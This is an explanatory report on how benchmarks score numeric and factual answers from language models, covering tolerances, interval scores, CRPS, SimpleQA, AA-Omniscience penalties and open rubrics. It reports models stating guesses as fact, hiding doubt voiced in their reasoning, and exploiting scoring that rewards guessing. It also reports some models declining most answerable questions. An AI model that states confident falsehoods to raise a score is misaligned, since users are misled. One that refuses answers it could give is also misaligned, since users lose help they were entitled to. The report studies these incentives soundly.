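*On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) showed that an evaluator can't get around this by asking for any finite set of the usual statistics, such as means and quantiles, and calculating the midpoint from them. The paper also discusses a simulation by Heinrich (2014) that drew samples from a distribution with two peaks and picked the value with the most sample points within a small tolerance. At every tolerance he tried, the chosen value was nearer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials. So an evaluator with the right rule can still pick the wrong answer when data are limited.

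Averaging over many tolerances does not preserve the target either. The answer a counts as a miss at every tolerance smaller than its error |a − y|, so adding up its misses over all tolerances gives the absolute error. The best answer under absolute error is the median. Mixing cutoffs worked for yes-or-no forecasts because the honest probability was a best report at every suitably weighted cutoff, whereas the best numeric answer can change with the tolerance.

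Shrinking the tolerance towards zero cannot produce a score that always makes the most likely value of a continuous quantity the best answer. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no such score exists, even if every belief has just one peak. For whole numbers, exact match is such a score, so under the exact-match rule for years in *ChartQAPro*, the best answer is the most likely year.

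### Scores for single numbers

The alternatives to a tolerance differ in what the model must submit and in which submission scores best. The table shows how they apply to the first example, where 45% of the probability is on day 10 and 55% is spread over days 30 to 80.

| Score | What the model submits | Best submission |
|---|---|---|
| Hit within 2 days | One day | Day 10 |
| Hit within 10 days | One day | Day 20 |
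| Absolute error | One day | Day 34, the median |
| Squared error | One day | Day 35, the day nearest the mean |
| Absolute percentage error | One day | Day 10 |
| Interval score, 90% | A range | Days 10 to 76 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | A full distribution | The model's actual beliefs |

Absolute and squared error measure how large a miss is, but not how sure the model was. They also reward different answers. Gneiting illustrates how much the choice of score matters by simulating 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean each day. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The informed forecaster has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has the lowest error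 relative to the forecast. When the informed forecaster knows that absolute error will be used and reports the median instead, her absolute error falls to 0.86.

Replacing a 5% tolerance with percentage error tends to reward answers that are much too low. The same miss is a larger percentage of a small true value than of a large one, so small values get extra weight. In the example, this moves the best answer from the median, day 34, to day 10.

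### Interval scores

An interval score lets a model express uncertainty by giving a range. The standard version, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end of the range. Moving the upper end outwards by one day adds 1 to the width and lowers the expected penalty by 20 times the probability that the truth lies beyond it, so widening the range improves the expected score until that probability falls to 5%. The same applies at the lower end. In the example, a range from day 10 to day 76 has an average penalty of 68, while a range from day 8 to day 12 has an average penalty of 477.

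Brehmer and Gneiting support using Winkler's score. Under many scores, the best answer is the range with 5% of the probability on each side, but Winkler's is the only one, up to rescaling, that treats both ends alike and doesn't change when a constant is added to every number. They also show that, in most practical settings, no score makes the shortest 90% range the best answer. Instructions should therefore ask for the 5% and 95% points rather than just a 90% range, since many different ranges contain 90% of the probability.

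Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, used 90% intervals for 1,000 forecasting questions about quantities such as the annual silver deficit. They applied Winkler's score to logarithms so that questions with very large answers would not dominate the average. Coverage, the share of true values that fell inside the intervals, was below 90% for all 11 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models were overconfident, which a hit rate for single answers could not have revealed.

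Coverage is itself a hit rate, and a model can raise it to 100% by giving infinitely wide ranges. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals on order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The intervals contained the truth 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, so asking for more confidence hardly changed the coverage. Building the 90% intervals from the model's internal probabilities raised coverage to 85% but worsened the interval score from 27.9 to 33.3 (lower is better). Widening the 99% intervals according to the errors on a separate set of questions improved the score from 237.6 to 109.0.

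### The continuous ranked probability score

A range cannot express everything in the example. "Day 10 to day 76" includes days 11 to 29, which the model has ruled out. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole distribution. For every possible cutoff c, the model's distribution implies a probability F(c) that the true value y is at most c. Each cutoff therefore defines a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds them all up:

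CRPS = ∫ (F(c) − 1[y ≤ c])² dc

Here 1[y ≤ c] is 1 if the true value is at most c and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Honest probabilities minimize the expected Brier score at every cutoff, so the honest distribution also minimizes the expected total.

This score separates the two models that both answered "day 10". If the 45% belief is correct, the model that holds it averages a CRPS of 13.7 days, and the model that claimed 95% averages 22.8. For a single number stated with certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so evaluators can compare bare answers and full distributions on the same scale. The best bare answer, day 34, averages 22.6, slightly better than the overconfident distribution.

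The practical difficulty is getting a distribution out of a language model. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) takes a date or quantity and a confidence level from the model and converts them into a bell curve. A bell curve could not represent a belief with two separate parts, like the one above. The paper also changes the score. The ordinary CRPS compares the forecast with the outcome itself, but the paper compares it with a second bell curve, centred on the true answer, whose width depends on how confident human forecasters were. Comparing with a spread-out curve makes the best report wider than the model's honest belief, so the modified score is no longer proper.

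Evaluators can avoid choosing a shape for the predicted distribution by asking the model for several quantiles, such as its estimates of the values that the truth has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Brehmer and Gneiting note that evaluators can score these quantiles by averaging interval scores, and that recent forecasting competitions have collected quantiles this way.

### When a tolerance is the right measure

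The hit rate within a tolerance is the right measure if errors inside the tolerance do no harm and all errors outside it are equally bad. A search team that can cover a radius of 25 km needs the location most likely to be within 25 km of the target. An answer that minimizes the average distance to the target could send the team to empty countryside between two likely sites. Evaluators should base the tolerance on the intended use and tell the model what it is.

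Tolerances also suit questions whose answers can be worked out. The tasks in *TerraBench* have verified numerical answers, and reviewers checked that the output requirements were neither unrealistically strict nor too lenient. An agent that chooses the right tools and settings has little uncertainty left to report, as does one reading a bar on a clear chart. Tolerances suit forecasts less well, because even a very good forecaster remains unsure, and scoring with a tolerance ignores most of what she knows.

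An evaluator who needs a tolerance can still measure confidence by asking the model for the probability that its answer is within the tolerance and scoring that probability with the Brier score. The evaluator must also report the hit rate, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd number with 0% confidence.

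## SimpleQA and the accuracy leaderboards

A question with a single right answer, such as a name, usually can't be scored with a tolerance, but a model that is unsure still has to decide whether to answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that accuracy leaderboards reward answering when abstaining would be better. They think this is one reason hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, persist. The same four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, circulated a first version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025.

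### How SimpleQA works

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. Paid trainers wrote 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had to have one undisputed answer that would not change over time. A second trainer had to arrive at the same answer independently, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had to be wrong, which kept out easy questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

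A language model grades each response against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade matters because Wei and colleagues wanted models to answer as many questions as they could while skipping those they were unsure of. They suggested summarizing performance in a single number with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

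The F-score discourages only guesses that are unlikely to be right. It equals 2C/(N + A), where C is the number of correct answers, A the number of attempts and N the number of questions. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, where p is the chance of being right. The attempt therefore raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% in 2024, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Kalai had pointed out this loophole to Wei and colleagues, who noted that a penalty for wrong answers would close it.

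Many people who use SimpleQA drop the third mark. Kalai and colleagues note that plain accuracy is often the headline figure, as in Google's announcement of Gemini 3. Google also created *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, and ranks models on it by F-score. The research organisation Epoch AI instead publishes the share of correct answers on its own leaderboard because that is easier to interpret.

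### Why abstaining never has the best expected score

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a guess always exists, whatever the model believes.

For a question with a finite list of plausible replies, some of them abstentions, a right-or-wrong grader gives each reply 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0, and accepts at least one of the other replies. The model assigns each of those other replies a probability of being accepted, which is also its expected score. These probabilities add up to at least 1 because the grader always accepts at least one of the replies. At least one reply therefore has an expected score above zero, while every abstention scores zero.

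The best guess at a stranger's birthday may have only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing gains only about 0.003 points per question. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing. The proof fails when "I don't know" is the right answer, as it is for some benchmark questions. For example, a test of social bias asks who planted a bomb when the text gives no way of telling.

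### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on all 4,326 questions, first with the question alone and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
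| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini had an accuracy 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. It gave about 200 more right answers, but also about 2,400 more wrong ones. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it attempted, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Even the F-score would have put GPT-5-mini ahead, by 23% to 21%.

When both models were told to guess, their order on accuracy reversed. The original gap therefore reflected willingness to guess, not knowledge. Both gaps are statistically significant, although the one after the instruction is only 1.6 points.

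The table also gives a rough idea of how accurate the withheld answers were. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer another 61.7% of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points. If its accuracy on the questions it already answered did not change, it got about 9% of the new ones right. Abstaining on those was better for anyone who minds a wrong answer more than about a tenth as much as they value a right one.

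OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the first version of the paper, gives somewhat different figures for the same two models. GPT-5-mini was right on 22% of questions and wrong on 26%, while o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The accuracy gap is smaller in these figures, but it still favours o4-mini. SimpleQA's first results, in 2024, showed the same pattern. GPT-4o was more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 38.2% to 28.9%, but it attempted 99% of the questions while Claude attempted 65%, and Claude was right more often when it answered.

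Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has added a short instruction to guess after each question on its *SimpleQA Verified* leaderboard. The instruction opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test", wording that Epoch AI chose after trying nine versions on 12 models. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Among the models that Epoch AI ran again, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The new ranking compares what models know more fairly, because a model that follows the instruction no longer loses points for being cautious when it isn't told to guess. But the leaderboard can't show whether a model recognises the questions it is likely to get wrong.

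### Ten popular benchmarks

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for caution. To find out how common it is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards that they considered influential in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which both collect existing tests, contributed five and six benchmarks, with three in common. The other two leaderboards each cover a single benchmark: SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

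Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades chat replies on a ten-point scale, but an abstention may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues picked these tests for their influence, so the result doesn't describe benchmarks in general. HELM's full collection has hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. The nine in ten also include at least one test, IFEval, where abstaining would make little sense because the tasks are things like writing a 300-word summary without commas. The criticism is much stronger for SWE-bench, where a model that says it can't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

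The paper's main practical conclusion from this review is that adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because a developer whose model becomes more cautious may gain on one specialised test and lose on nine famous ones. The paper proposes changing how the famous ones are scored instead.

### False statements from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not to benchmarks or leaderboards.

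Pretraining uses the log score, which is strictly proper, so it rewards honest probabilities for the next piece of text. A model with honest probabilities can still write false statements. If it has no information about when someone was born, and the sentence so far is "She was born on", the honest forecast spreads the probability over all the dates. The model writes by drawing from its forecast, so it picks one date, and the sentence is almost certainly false.

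The formal argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose that a test consists half of valid statements from the training text and half of random plausible errors. A pretrained model can serve as a classifier for this test: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − V/E − δ

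Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the 1/E threshold.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for errors that the classifier accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, at least twice that share. The argument is less direct for valid statements that the classifier rejects, which are those the model gives a probability of 1/E or less. They make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model must devote about as much of its output to statements with probabilities that low. Nearly all of that output is false if errors far outnumber truths, as they do with birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

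For facts that follow no pattern, this implies that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing, published in 1953 by I. J. Good, who also proposed the log score. If a fifth of the samples so far have appeared only once, the next sample has roughly a one-in-five chance of being new, and the model can only guess a birthday it hasn't seen.

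A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid the errors the bound implies, but it would predict text very poorly, and δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is close to the bound, so the bound can't be much higher in this setting.

The setting is simplified, with error-free training text and independent facts. It fits cases such as country capitals well, which models rarely get wrong because capitals appear many times in the text. It does not explain why models often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how a neural network stores titles. They also cite an empirical follow-up by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirms the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once.

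### Does scoring keep models guessing?

If pretraining produces the falsehoods, later training could still teach models to abstain. The claim about benchmarks is that accuracy scores hinder this. The proof shows which reply scores best, and the comparison of the two OpenAI models shows that a leaderboard can rank the more careful one lower, but neither shows that a leaderboard made any model less careful.

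For accuracy leaderboards to make models guess more, developers must choose between training methods or versions by their accuracy, and the choice must favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, but they don't document any such choice. They do show that the pressure to favour guessing exists. In their experiment, a simple method of reducing errors also lowered the accuracy of four frontier models. OpenAI's post is more carefully worded than the paper's title. In it, OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess.

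Recent releases count against a strong version of the claim, because some developers are evidently willing to release cautious models that score lower on accuracy leaderboards. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, the newer of the two OpenAI models, even though it scored lower on the company's own benchmark. Anthropic released two models that declined most of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, wants benchmarks to score abstentions separately, but agrees that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models. He expects new scoring rules to affect which models developers select, but to affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark.

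Comparing the same model before and after training on right-or-wrong answers would give better evidence. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made comparisons of this kind in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 questions a model should not answer outright, for example because the question rests on a false premise or lacks a necessary detail. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. They measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

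The best-known result is that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, but that average covers only two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open family of models with a public version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose when the model learned from example answers, and again when it learned from preferences between answers. It fell in the last stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify as correct. This comparison comes closer to testing the causal claim because it isolates the stage with right-or-wrong rewards, but it covers only one family of models, and the rewards came from training tasks, not a leaderboard.

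Larger reasoning budgets raised the reasoning models' accuracy, but their abstention stayed flat or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. One would expect this if training had discouraged models from expressing doubt, but not if they simply couldn't tell which questions were unanswerable.

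Experiments with small models confirm that rewards can change how often a model abstains. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for declining unanswerable questions, which improved its abstention without much loss on answerable ones. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics kept answering nearly everything under a low penalty for errors, and abstained on at least 99% of problems under a penalty sixteen times as high. It had abstained on only 2% before training, so the low penalty preserved its tendency to answer. This is more consistent with scoring sustaining guessing than with scoring creating it. It is hard to check whether the same happens in the largest models because their developers don't document the rewards they use, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out.

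### People who prefer confident answers

A rival explanation is that the problem comes from human feedback rather than benchmarks. Developers also train models on human judgments of which of two responses is better, usually through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those judgments. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down responses that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound as if they know the answer. If so, reforming the leaderboards would leave much of the problem in place.

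*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer with a hedge. The models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing long responses may worsen this bias, since hedges add words, but does not test this directly.

In the Tülu results, the preference stage mostly increased abstention, so learning from preferences doesn't necessarily make a model abstain less. This is evidence against the rival explanation, which may still hold for other companies' preference data.

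The two explanations also account for different behaviour. Scoring by accuracy rewards guessing but gives no extra credit for stating the guess as fact. A preference for confident responses can explain why models leave out the hedge. A confident falsehood involves both behaviours, so each explanation may correctly account for part of it.

Whether users dislike hedges is less clear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI system's statements. When the researchers hedged all of the wrong statements and only those, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When hedges were placed according to the system's own uncertainty, 69% of them were on wrong statements. People accepted 49% of the correct statements that were hedged by mistake, compared with 87% without the hedge, though none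 of the differences in this second condition was statistically significant. The study measured whether people accepted the statements, not whether they liked the system. Still, if misplaced hedges do make people reject correct answers, a developer whose model hedges in the wrong places has a reason to remove the hedges even without a leaderboard.

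## AA-Omniscience and a fixed penalty for wrong answers

Accuracy leaderboards encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. The simplest fix is to subtract a point for each wrong answer, as *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, does. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched the test in November 2025. It argued then that a model should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

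### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer.

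Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then publishes three figures:

- accuracy, the percentage of all questions answered correctly
- net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which runs from −100 to 100
- hallucination rate, the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct

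Partial answers and abstentions add nothing to the net score. A penalty of 1 puts the break-even confidence at 50%, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, got only 16% of the questions right but scored higher, about −6, because it often abstained.

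### Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, then added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

On 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), at 68%, but its net score of 46 ranked third. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The benchmark has 3,000 questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain the eight-point gap between the two models' net scores.

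These figures are enough to work out how often each model was wrong. Fable's share of wrong answers is 68 − 46 = 22%. If Carbon was right on c% of the questions, it was wrong on 0.11 × (100 − c)%, so

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

which gives c ≈ 58.6 and a share of wrong answers of about 4.6%. With a penalty of L points, the two models tie when

68 − 22L = 58.6 − 4.6L

or L ≈ 0.54. This calculation is not Artificial Analysis' own. Because the company rounds its figures, the true tie could be anywhere between about 0.48 and 0.60.

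| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | 80% | −20 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Per 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on whether nine more right answers outweigh 17 more wrong ones, which the test doesn't measure.

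Accuracy and net score can rank the same model first. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led both rankings on the older questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43.

### New versions that answer more often

The penalty matters most when a developer changes how readily a model answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the older questions, Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%). Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score, which uses a penalty of 1, stayed level. Accuracy alone shows an improvement, while a penalty of 4 would have clearly lowered the score.

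Anthropic also publishes net scores in its system cards, the safety and capability reports released with its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three tests of factual knowledge without web search, including an internal set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. The main figure is again correct answers minus incorrect ones. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but its net score is slightly lower.

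A published penalty evidently does not stop a developer from releasing a model that guesses more. In another example, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy seven points higher than Opus 4.8 but a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%.

### A hallucination rate near zero

A model that never answers is never wrong, so its hallucination rate is zero. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. When a user on the model's download page asked whether it was a mistake that it had beaten the frontier models, its developer, OpenBMB, replied that a small model can get such a result by frequently refusing to answer, and that this doesn't show superior knowledge.

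Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model a net score of −1, the best in its size class. Together, the two figures imply that it got at most about 1% of the questions right. MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model from the same family, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, but its net score was −12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So the net score also favours abstaining over giving answers that are more often wrong than right.

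A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues were aware of this problem and suggested reducing the penalty to 0.5 in a future version. Refusing everything is much less competitive now that the leaders score around 50, but it still beats any model with a negative score.

The hallucination rate can get worse when a model improves. Fable gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is 69% of the 32 replies that were not correct. If Fable had answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, the same 22 wrong answers would be 71% of the remaining 31.

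This affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which uses accuracy (weighted 10%) and one minus the hallucination rate (weighted 5%) instead of the net score. Fable's extra right answer would add 0.10 points through accuracy but subtract about 0.11 through the hallucination rate, cancelling the gain. A model that never answered would get all five points for not hallucinating.

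### A penalty of four for retrieval products

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products search a customer's documents and have a language model answer from them. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three such products using a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, which puts the break-even confidence at 80%. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

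The researchers gave every product the same 1,000 web documents, one for each question in SimpleQA Verified, and asked each question three times. They did not tell the products about the penalty. Eighteen of the documents did not contain the answer. A product that relies on its documents should decline those questions, so the researchers counted any answer to them as wrong, even if it was true.

| Product | Right | Declined | Answered when the document lacked the answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 | Score, penalty 9 |
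|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini's product ranked first on accuracy, second at a penalty of 1 or 4, and last at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 4, it trailed OpenAI's product by a margin that narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance, and its lead over CustomGPT.ai's product could easily have been due to chance. Without any documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% of the questions correctly and scored −1.93, whereas declining every question would have earned it zero.

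The order also changes because a special rule counts answers to unsupported questions as wrong, even when they are true. The 18 unsupported questions came up 54 times in total for each product. Gemini's product answered 53 times, and 33 of those answers were true, but under the rule each true answer lost 4 points instead of gaining 1. Without the rule, the published counts would put Gemini's product ahead of OpenAI's at a penalty of 1 and keep it ahead of CustomGPT.ai's even at 9. OpenAI's would still lead at 4. The rule makes sense for a customer who needs every answer to come from the documents, but it means the score measures how closely a product keeps to the documents as well as how willing it is to guess.

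The researchers also explicitly instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents had no answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did not get this instruction, because of an interface limitation that the researchers noticed only afterwards, yet it declined most often. The test therefore shows clearly that the products differ in how often they decline, but it is weaker evidence about which product is best.

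### Exam penalties and willingness to guess

Examiners have penalized wrong answers for about a century. The usual correction for guessing on a question with k options is to subtract 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. The SAT, a US college admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on its five-option questions until a 2016 redesign removed the penalty.

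With the quarter-point penalty, the break-even confidence was 20%, the same as the chance of a blind guess being right. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of guessing correctly from the rest, for an expected gain of about 0.06 points. Leaving the question blank was never the better choice on average, so students who did so out of caution lost marks, even if they knew as much as the students who guessed.

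The economist Katherine Baldiga tested the effect of penalizing wrong answers in an experiment published in 2014, using practice questions from SAT history tests. Without a penalty, everybody answered every question. With a small penalty and the questions presented as an SAT, women skipped more of them than men did, although the two groups were equally knowledgeable and confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions got lower scores than others with the same knowledge.

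Chile later removed the penalty from its national college entrance exam. Katherine Coffman (formerly Baldiga) and David Klinowski reported in 2020 that the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank by 70% afterward. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among strong students.

As in an exam, an AI model's net score depends on both what it knows and how willing it is to answer. Suppose two models know the same amount, but one answers whenever it is more than 50% confident and the other only when it is more than 90% confident. The cautious model gives up an expected 0.4 points on every question where it is 70% sure. Mixing the two is less of a defect here than in an exam, because AA-Omniscience is meant to measure when a model answers as well as what it knows. But a low net score doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge, guesses too much or abstains too much.

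### Choosing the penalty

A penalty represents the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, which varies by user. Someone who checks every answer loses a few minutes to a wrong one, so a penalty well below 1 may suit them best. For someone who acts on answers without checking them, even a penalty of 4 may be too low. At the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable and Carbon would be nearly tied, so a modest change in the penalty could determine which company leads the ranking.

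No single penalty can suit both users. A leaderboard can publish the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers so that anyone can compute a score with their own penalty. A paper by do Rosario and colleagues does something similar and reports scores at four penalties.

Recomputing the score with a different penalty assumes that the model would have given the same answers. Fable scores −130 at a penalty of 9, but the questions it answered did not state that penalty. If they had, Fable might have abstained more often, which is a reason to state the penalty in the question.

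### Confidence in the answers given

Very different models can get the same net score. A model that answers half of the questions, all correctly, and abstains on the rest scores 50, as does a model that answers every question and gets three quarters of them right. Accuracy distinguishes the two models, but neither accuracy nor the net score shows which of the second model's answers are likely to be wrong. As with any fixed penalty, a correct answer earns the same credit regardless of how confident the model was.

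The grading of AA-Omniscience also discourages a model from expressing doubt in words. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model answers a question about who devised a famous thought experiment in philosophy. It says it doesn't know but names two possible people, one of whom is correct. The grader must mark this reply as not attempted, so it scores zero. A model that is 60% sure of one name would expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points from stating it without a warning. A user would probably rather have the name with a warning, but the scoring rewards leaving the warning out.

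## Test questions that state the penalty for a wrong answer

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, but its questions don't mention the deduction. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, a format they call an open rubric. A model can then decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the harm of a wrong answer depends on the situation. Inventing a capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous, whereas inventing a meaning for an acronym does little damage. If a benchmark hides its penalty, a model that happens to answer too often or abstain too often can outscore one whose confidence matches its accuracy. They propose adding open rubrics, which state the penalty, to the benchmarks that already dominate the leaderboards.

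### The rule in the question

The rule appears in square brackets after the question. Moon reprints the wording for a 75% threshold: "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct." For ordinary accuracy, the rule is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure. Abstention is scored as incorrect."

This version rewards abstaining instead of penalizing errors, but the incentive is the same. Adding 3 to every score and dividing by 4 turns a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer into a reward of 0.75 for abstaining.

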